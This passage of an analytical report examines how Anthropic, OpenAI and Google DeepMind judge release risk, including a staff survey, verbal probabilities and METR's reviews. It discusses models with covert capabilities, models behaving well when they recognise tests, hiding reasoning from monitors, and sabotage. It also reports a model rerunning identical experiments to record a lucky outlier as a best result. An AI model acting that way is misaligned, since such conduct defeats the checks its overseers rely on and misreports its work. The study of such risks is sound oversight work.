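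A safety case could make judgement easier to examine, since a reviewer can challenge each step separately and even assign it a probability. It could also make anchoring worse. The people who write the case are arguing for a conclusion, and a reviewer who starts with their document sees the evidence in the order that best supports that conclusion.

### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a fuller account of its procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. The policy centres on risk reports, which the company promises to publish every three to six months. The steps are:

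1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.
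4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

Two people normally decide, and the board and the trust find out afterwards. But if a decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The extra check seems sensible here, because that argument could justify releasing a model that is quite dangerous in absolute terms.

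Outside review is mostly optional. Anthropic commits to it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's notes on policy changes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one for the August report. The evaluation group METR did review one section of that report, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company redacted nothing, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

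Anthropic's risk reports don't coincide with launches, but when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the first version of the current policy, Mowshowitz complains that there is no gate a model must pass before release, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That is slightly too harsh for the current version, which makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving deployment decisions. But he is right that the standard is loose. The policy asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely without fixing how unlikely, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

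The evidence behind the argument has also become harder to interpret. In the August report, Anthropic says it is less confident about its newest internal model than it was in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When tests stop distinguishing between models, reviewers have to rely more on opinion. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that the model had reached a threshold.

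Anthropic comes closest of the three companies to checking its old judgements. Each risk report must discuss whether certain decisions made since the last report to start using powerful models internally still look reasonable given new information. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the company also raised its rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible" between February and August, after it discovered a long-standing gap in its filters.

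That kind of review is useful, but without numbers it can't measure calibration. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year doesn't measure it either, because it checks whether staff followed the procedure, not whether their conclusions were right.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind organises its reviews around Critical Capability Levels, its name for capability thresholds. In April 2026 it added a second kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. In a post about an earlier revision, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The phrase is welcome because it implies that someone asks how large the risk is and, separately, whether to accept it. The company doesn't say in the post what level of risk is acceptable.

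Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves the release of models and other forums that review the products Google builds with them. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council sits above these forums, and its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google says the council complements the launch forums, so it probably doesn't vote on individual releases.

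According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release. That body may be the Launch Review forum, but the phrase could also describe several others.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April, added a section on governance. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the revision overall but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The complaint is fair when the framework is compared with Anthropic's numbered steps, because it identifies only the forum that makes decisions and not the people, as Anthropic does.

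### Which elicitation steps appear in the documents

The methods in the previous section suggest five things to look for: private estimates before any discussion, numerical probabilities, a record of who disagreed, a vote, and a later comparison of judgements with outcomes.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent first estimates | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
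| Numerical probabilities of harm | Not shown | Not shown; the August report uses words | Not shown |
| Recorded dissent | Not shown | Partly: written feedback goes to the decision-makers, the board and the trust | Not shown |
| Vote | Not shown | Not shown; the board and trust must approve in one special case | Not shown; a forum approves |
| Later scoring of judgements | Not shown | Partly: reports revisit some decisions, without scores | Not shown |

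"Not shown" means only that the published documents don't show a practice. For example, OpenAI's advisers might write down private probabilities before every meeting. It would be odd for OpenAI not to mention this, since disclosing it would make the process look better, but companies also leave out details that are dull or that a lawyer would prefer not to publish.

Some of Anthropic's written feedback occasionally becomes public. In 2025 the company published a pilot risk report with an internal review of it, and announced the report on its Alignment Science blog. METR later saw a draft internal review of another report, as it notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the August report, Anthropic had its Claude model write a review of one section.

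A colleague who reads a draft that rates a risk as "low" may anchor on that rating, so feedback on a draft isn't an independent estimate. Anthropic could fix this with little extra work by asking each reviewer to give a numerical estimate of the risk after reading the test results and before opening the draft.

The company also lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. These measures are good protection against a cover-up, but they aren't designed for an employee who thinks everyone followed the rules and puts the risk at 5% when the report implies 1%.

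### What the US government adds

These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but governments have started to build on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account and write them into reporting requirements. OpenAI now has a second document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the company's official framework under California's law on advanced AI and as the public summary of the framework that the European code requires. Such a law can make a company describe its procedure and follow it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone in government will check whether the company's rating of "low" was right.

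Federal agencies are more directly involved when they test a model themselves. In August, while tightening security around Astra, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test what the model could do. Agencies may know things about attackers that a company does not, so their tests could improve the factual judgement. But OpenAI's promise covered testing the model, not approving its release, so it wouldn't by itself settle whose view prevailed if an agency found something alarming and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how serious it was.

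The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, adds a role for outside auditors. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, which may make the first audits hard to compare.

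OpenAI has gone further into detail than the accord's deadlines. It has signed agreements with four outside organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look at whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
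- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

OpenAI says that this work supports its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor of those controls can establish that a monitoring system exists, covers the systems it should and catches a certain share of planted misbehaviour. The company still has to judge whether the remaining risk is 0.1% or 2%, and whether that is acceptable.

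None of the terms described here calls for independent first estimates, numerical probabilities, recorded dissent, a vote or later scoring of estimates. The audits could still help with scoring, although that isn't their purpose, because their results could answer calibration questions. For example, before Apollo reports, each member of OpenAI's advisory group could write down the share of covert actions they expect the safeguards to catch.

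### Words as probabilities in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is unusually open about its reasoning. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions, sets out eight numbered claims that fit together into an argument. Almost every claim contains a verbal probability or a rating. These are some of them, in shortened form:

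| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations | "very unlikely" |
| 5 | Staff and safeguards head off catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment limited to certain contexts | "likely" |
| 6 | They head off catastrophic harm from the unknown, widespread kind | "somewhat likely" |
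| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | "low" |

Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model get around the checks its developers rely on, for example by planning without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

Anthropic treats each type of risk as the product of three factors: the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. For unknown, widespread misalignment, the first factor comes from Claim 3 and the last from Claim 6. None of the eight headline claims includes a verbal rating of the second factor, the expected harm.

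Suppose three readers turn the words into numbers. For simplicity, they consider only one possible catastrophe, and all three assume a 10% chance that a misaligned model would cause it if nothing stopped it. These figures are hypothetical and don't come from Anthropic.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" to exist | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
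| "Somewhat likely" to be headed off | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Chance that nobody heads it off | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Resulting risk | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 570 | about 1 in 220 |

C's risk estimate is more than 22 times A's, although each of them could defend their reading of the words. If the company's limit were one in 1,000, A would approve the model and the other two would not. These estimates all use the same value for the middle factor. If A put it at 1% and C at 50%, A would get one in 50,000 and C about one in 44. C's estimate would then be more than a thousand times A's, even though neither disagreed with anything in the report.

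The words cause a different problem in Claim 3, where Anthropic combines four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, a set of tests of the model's behaviour, each suggest that this kind of misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest it is "somewhat unlikely", and so does an examination of the actual training. From these Anthropic concludes "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four ratings.

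Whether that follows depends on how much the four overlap. Say a reader starts at 50% and takes "unlikely" as 20% and "somewhat unlikely" as 35%. If the lines of evidence are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

(0.20/0.80) × (0.35/0.65) × (0.35/0.65) × (0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.018

This is a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If the four are really the same evidence described in different ways, the probability stays near 20%.

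They do overlap somewhat, because much of the evidence has the form "we looked and didn't find it", which means little if a model can hide. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic itself notes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. So suppose that a model with strong covert capabilities would pass every check whether or not it was misaligned, which would put the reader back at 50%. With "unlikely" in Claim 1 also taken as 20%, the overall probability is

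0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 11%

If the reader takes "unlikely" in Claim 1 to mean 5% and changes nothing else, the result falls to about 4%. The starting point of 50% is arbitrary and probably too pessimistic, but the arithmetic shows that the argument is most sensitive to how the reader interprets this one word. That interpretation affects the result more than all four lines of evidence under Claim 3, and a reader going through the claims in order could easily miss this.

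Ratings such as "low" are also hard to add up. The total risk is the sum of several parts, and Anthropic rates at least three of them "low". If "low" means anything up to 1%, those three could total 3%, and the rating scale doesn't show whether 3% is still low. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as finding that the claims imply a "very low" risk from the dangers they cover, then making its final rating "low" because of its increased uncertainty. He agrees with this cautious judgement, but the labels don't show how large the adjustment was.

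### How differently people read the words

Morgan's paper on expert elicitation reports that senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, all experts in the same field, put numbers on words for the chance that a substance causes cancer. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between advisers by a factor of about 10,000. The highest they would call "not likely" varied even more, and some advisers' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

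The errors can also be consistently in one direction. In *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) studied how the public reads the probability words of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives each word a fixed numerical range. People tended to take the words as closer to 50% than the panel meant. If that holds for risk reports, some readers will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than Anthropic intended, so vague words don't always benefit a company.

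Stating likelihoods in words rather than numbers can muddle a debate, as Mowshowitz's commentary shows. He rejects Claim 6 because he thinks nobody is likely to have dealt with misalignment that nobody has detected. He then concedes that Anthropic says only "somewhat likely", "which is not that likely". Readers can't tell whether he and Anthropic almost agree or disagree widely, but they could if each had given a percentage, such as 60% and 20%.

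### The case for words

Still, there are decent reasons to prefer words to numbers. No data exist that could separate a 3% chance of hidden misalignment from a 5% chance, and journalists and politicians would soon repeat a published figure without its caveats. Mowshowitz says he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from a model's individual actions. An author in that position may believe that one thing is less likely than another but have no idea how likely either is. The terms "unlikely" and "very unlikely" let the author rank the two without implying a more precise estimate.

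Numbers also bring back the incentive to produce low estimates, which worries Koessler and colleagues. A lawyer might prefer that no number existed, and a report in words is clearly better than no report. Words may even keep attention on the reasoning. Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's claims one by one and attacked the arguments, whereas a headline figure of 0.3% might have led to a long dispute about the figure.

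Giving a range weakens the objection about false precision. Anthropic could write "very unlikely (between 0.5% and 5%)", which is no more exact than the author's belief and would still have ruled out Reader C's interpretation. Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the climate panel's words more consistently when a numerical range appeared beside each one. The panel's own scale wouldn't be much use in a release review, because its "very unlikely" covers everything below 10%, so one chance in eleven and one in a million can share a label. A scale for catastrophes would need several more steps at the bottom, perhaps one for each factor of ten.

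A company worried that published numbers could lead to headlines or lawsuits can still record them privately. If each person who drafted the August report had written a number next to every claim, Anthropic could have checked whether they meant the same thing by "unlikely" before combining their judgements.

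## A staff survey used to rule out a capability

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model couldn't, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. This is the best-documented use of expert opinion in a release review, because Anthropic published the question and the spread of answers, and METR later reviewed the survey in detail.

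### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 capability threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. The company worries that such a model could speed up the development of stronger models until Anthropic's methods for assessing and limiting risk no longer kept up.

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly do the job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, a model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. On a suite of small research tasks it scored 0.61, just over the limit of 0.6.

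Passing the test tasks doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job. The tasks have clear success criteria, while a researcher may spend weeks on a problem that nobody has fully defined. But once a model passes the tests, they can't be used to rule out the capability, so Anthropic asked people who had worked with the model. The company conceded that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

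The survey was meant to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision. Anthropic did not set in advance how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold. It wrote only that it would broadly expect many, from most or all areas of its technical work, if a model had crossed it.

### Sixteen answers and five conversations

The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, with a probability above 50%. The staff answered as follows:

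| Answer | Number of staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Nobody could choose anything lower than "unlikely".

Several of the five people who didn't choose "unlikely" also gave answers that seemed to contradict that response. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, and some reported that it had barely sped up their work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card therefore gives the result as 0 of 16. In its risk report for that month, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold as defined, without mentioning the five initial answers.

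So five conversations reduced the share of people answering "yes" from 31% to zero. The written comments were more mixed. Staff said the model had enough "raw power" for the job and, with some hand-holding, sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in under a day. They also found that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise a plan when new information came in. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the system card that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling.

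### METR's objections

METR began reviewing this part of the risk report in March, a month after the model's release. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR rated the severity of each objection and rated none "critical", meaning that it would probably overturn the conclusion. The other possible ratings were "significant", for an issue that adds real uncertainty, and "minor", for one that is very unlikely to change the conclusion.

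**The answer options were too coarse (significant).** All 16 people could have believed there was a 40% chance that the model would become a replacement researcher, and Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16. The result therefore falls far short of supporting a "very low" risk. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely (under 1%)" or letting people write a percentage.

Percentages would also have let Anthropic score how accurate each answer was, starting by May, because the question had a three-month horizon. If the model didn't become a replacement, an answer of 45% would get a Brier score of 0.20 and an answer of 1% would get 0.0001, though both people would have ticked the same box in this survey. The check wouldn't be perfect, because the question was whether the company *could* turn the model into a replacement, and perhaps nobody tried very hard.

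**Staff may be badly calibrated about this (significant).** Because of its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR is sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubts that people who haven't used a model much can judge the upper limit of what the model could do with better tools.

The survey gives some reason to share that doubt. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Their jobs differ, so some of that spread may be real, but it's hard to believe all of it is. The speed-up test also suggests that it is hard for researchers who have used only the standard tools to guess what future tools will add. The model's result with the experimental scaffold was more than double its result with the standard one.

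**The wording was slanted (minor).** Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is its name for the next level of safeguards up. It told staff at the start that their answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 "out or in", and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks the table's label in particular might anchor staff on a low view of the model, though it doesn't object to telling them the survey's purpose. Experiments on anchoring make such an effect plausible, but its size here is unknown. Anthropic's summary in the risk report was also slightly stronger than the survey question, because it left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the scaffolding.

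**Sixteen people is a small sample (minor).** If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, even an undisputed 0 of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff answering "yes", at 95% confidence. The original 5 of 16 would be compatible with 11% to 59%. METR is probably right to call this minor, because a larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely but wouldn't correct it if most employees misjudge what the model could do with better tools.

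**One person never answered the question (significant in the original review).** Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly said the threshold was unmet. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but METR objects that the published result counts a missing answer as a "no". It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people chose "under 50%" after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to restore the word "modest", so it wrote an updated review without those two objections and released it alongside the original.

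METR also had two significant objections to the argument built on the survey. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for every other dangerous field of research. METR thinks this is probably right but wants Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. Second, a model that can't fully automate research might still accelerate it enormously, for instance by running all the experiments while humans choose the direction. The main survey question asked only about replacing a researcher, so even perfectly calibrated answers would not have revealed that danger.

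### Why checking only one side moves the count

The remaining objection is that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR rates this as minor too, and is mostly concerned about pressure, since an employee may find it harder to stand by an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. But one-sided follow-up would shift the result even if everyone was honest and felt no pressure.

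A hypothetical survey asks 20 staff whether a model meets a threshold. Ten believe it does and ten believe it doesn't, but two people on each side misread the question and give the opposite of their real view. The mistakes cancel out, so the first tally is still 10 to 10. The organisers then recheck only the "yes" answers. They correct the answers of the two people who meant "no", but miss the two who meant "yes" and answered "no".

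| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| What people really think | 10 | 10 |
| First answers | 10 | 10 |
| After rechecking only the "yes" answers | 8 | 12 |
| After rechecking everybody | 10 | 10 |

Each correction was right, but the final tally is less accurate than the one before it. If the organisers had rechecked only the "no" answers, the tally would have been 12 to 8 in the opposite direction.

The follow-up to Anthropic's survey could lower the number of "yes" answers from five or leave it unchanged, but it could not raise it. Someone among the 11 who answered "unlikely" might have pictured a harder test than the real one, such as replacing a senior researcher, and Anthropic didn't check. It had a decent reason to contact people whose answers contradicted each other, but only "several" of the five had given such answers, and it contacted all five. An even-handed rule would have covered anyone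 with conflicting answers, whether they had answered "yes" or "unlikely". For example, one respondent reported a 700% gain in productivity. If that person also called the model an unlikely replacement, it would have been worth asking why, but the published results don't show which answer they gave.

The people who became "more pessimistic upon reflection" raise a slightly different problem. Structured methods give everybody a chance to reconsider. In this survey, 11 people kept their first answer, while the organisers sent direct messages to five, who must have realised that their answer had attracted attention.

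Anthropic could have done this better without much difficulty by sending all 16 respondents a written clarification of the threshold, asking each for a second private answer, and then publishing both tallies.

### What speaks for Anthropic

Outsiders can make most of these criticisms only because Anthropic disclosed the relevant information. In the system card, it published the 11–3–2 split, explained why five people had changed their answers, and warned that assessments like this would become "substantially more ambiguous". It also gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the five conversations. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five people hard, although it saw only the summaries.

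Surveying a broader group of staff was also reasonable. Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on its heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. The February sample deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic acknowledges that people who use a model less know less about it, which is roughly METR's complaint about calibration. There may be no ideal sample. METR suggests reporting how long each participant had used the model and with what access, which would at least let readers judge for themselves.

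A mistaken "no" would also have mattered less than it might seem. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a certain level of security and a report arguing that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. The model already had that security, and Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on subjective judgements like this one. It published the report within days of the release. Because the judgement was so uncertain, taking the precautions that a "yes" would have required was probably more valuable than improving the questionnaire.

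METR also agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it found the evidence in the risk report "inadequate to establish this". On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research.

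Those months of use came after the February decision, however, so Anthropic could not have relied on them. A release review can reach the right answer on weak evidence, and an outside reviewer who checks the answer later will naturally give the review credit for being right. The review should instead be judged by what the 16 survey answers justified at the time, which according to METR was not very much.

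### The surveys after February

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The raw answers were surprisingly similar, but Anthropic handled them differently.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it was already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it could be one within three months | 3 (over 50% likely) | 4 (a 50% chance) |
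| Follow-up | Only with those five | None |
| Published result | 0 of 16 | The raw numbers |
| Main basis for the rule-out | The survey | The Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement |

Dropping the follow-up removed the one-sided correction from the data, but Anthropic still made some of that correction when it interpreted the answers. It wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had the time before. The earlier procedure could hardly have produced any other result, so the earlier drop isn't much of a reason to discount the new answers. The raw tally is a better guide, though some of the five and some of the other 13 may have misread the question.

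Anthropic called the results consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, replied that this was the wrong question. What matters is whether the results are *inconsistent* with the model being a replacement, and he thought they weren't. (His sentence contains a stray "not", as a reader pointed out, but the meaning is clear enough.)

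Who is right depends on how many people would say "yes" about a model that could do the job. If half of all technical staff would, the chance of getting five or fewer "yes" answers out of 18 is about 5%, and the survey is decent evidence against the capability. If only a third would, perhaps because people are slow to believe such a thing about their own work, the chance is 41% and the survey is very weak evidence. Anthropic had said in February that it would expect "many" such answers, which suggests the higher share. But it never put a number on "many", so readers can choose whichever share suits them. Anthropic could easily have written down an expected share before sending out the survey.

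By then the survey had little influence anyway. Anthropic had redefined the threshold so that a model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or else dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The new definition is an improvement because it covers METR's point about acceleration, but the survey's headline question was still about entry-level staff, so it no longer matched the threshold. The change also makes it hard to score Anthropic's February prediction that, "with high probability", models in the near future could cross the old threshold. Once the company had adopted a new one, it had less reason to find out whether they did.

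Anthropic now ruled out the capability mainly on the basis of its experience using Mythos Preview every day. It explained that the Responsible Scaling Officer had talked with employees, watched how their work was going, and made a qualitative judgement that the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers. The company admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this judgement clear to others.

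Anthropic described some of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, a user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, and a triple-check the user requested turned up four more bugs, including an invented function. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. A human researcher would be criticized for doing such things. But Anthropic picked these examples from internal reports of problems, so they show how the model fails without showing how often. One could compile a similar list for most human researchers, though the failures would be rather less strange.

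Anthropic also introduced a statistical check that combines many test scores into one index to measure whether its models are improving faster than they used to. Their rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts split the timeline. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research, which is again a judgement that the index can't confirm or refute. The company also reported being moderately less confident that the danger hadn't yet arrived.

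The survey had many flaws, but moving away from it was in one respect a step back. It put a bad question to only 16 people, but it left a record of the question and the answers, which METR could examine and criticise. When one well-informed person forms an impression from many conversations, outsiders have no tally to recount and can't tell whether the alarming conversations got more scrutiny than the reassuring ones. The officer may well judge better than the average respondent, but nobody outside the company can check that.

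In September, the contents list of the system card for Mythos 5.1 had headings for the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, measures of how much it accelerates research, and external testing, but no longer had one for a staff survey. Anthropic judged that the model "remains well below" its human researchers and engineers, much as it had judged Mythos 5 in June. This time METR had tested the model before the release, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of Mythos 5.1.

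## Outside reviews and what came to light after approval

Besides its May 2026 review, which criticised the staff survey, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but thought much less of the arguments. Over the same period, several facts came out that the people who approved the models hadn't known, and some of these facts bear on how confident those people should have been.

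### Four reviews

The first review was a trial run, covering a practice report that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025 on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review and some test data. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. They hoped to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by publication.

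In answer to a question on the checklist, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR agreed with the low rating and called the analysis "mostly adequate".

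METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR graded 15 of Anthropic's claims and disagreed outright with none, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight. For example, it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave well during it. In 2025 METR had found problems of this kind in only three of 16 claims. That comparison is slightly unfair to the later report, because the 2025 grades apply to a text Anthropic had already revised and the 2026 grades to the draft METR first received. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible".

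The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues covers the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

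The November review had by far the best access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that they saw internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe they had.

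| | October 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | Misalignment, models up to July 2026 | Automated research, models up to July 2026 |
| Access | Unredacted report, checklist, written answers, one structured staff interview | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal report only | Private report, internal data, staff interviews |
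| Time | About ten weeks from first draft to publication | Three weeks from first draft to final text | "Relatively lightweight" | 11 weeks, four researchers |
| Anthropic's rights | Check before publication; changed nothing | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one point | Veto and redaction; redacted nothing | Redaction; used heavily |
| Is the risk low? | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, as a best guess | Agrees |
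| Is the case sound? | Mostly | Significant problems in 8 of 15 claims | "Far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment | Threshold plausibly crossed already |

Calling the risk low is consistent with saying that an early warning threshold has been crossed, because the threshold exists to give the company time to strengthen its precautions before the danger becomes serious. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet the threshold, capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and didn't see the redacted evidence. On her reading of the published findings, Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet"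 the threshold. These positions may be only a few months apart, but words like "plausible" and "may" make it hard to be sure.

As with the staff survey, METR could accept the conclusion for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report, so its agreement is weak evidence for Anthropic's method. If the October reviewers are right, the risk was low mostly because the models were limited, and they are becoming less so. If Anthropic's method reached the right answer in July for the wrong reasons, it might keep giving that answer after the risk is no longer low.

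### Drafts as a feedback round

The reviewers and the company exchange text before anything is published. Anthropic sent METR its Opus 4.6 report on February 11, 2026. METR replied with questions, some of which took several messages to settle, and sent a draft review on February 25. Anthropic revised its report by March 3, and METR updated its review by March 4. This exchange resembles a feedback round in Delphi, but it has only two participants and neither is anonymous. Anthropic also wrote the report, holds most of the evidence and could at that time veto publication of METR's review.

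The exchange clearly improves the reports. In 2025 METR's list shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9, and Anthropic's March 2026 revision removed another 2 significant and 6 minor ones. These reductions don't show that the models became safer or that anybody's estimate became more accurate, because a company can often resolve an objection by rewording an overconfident sentence.

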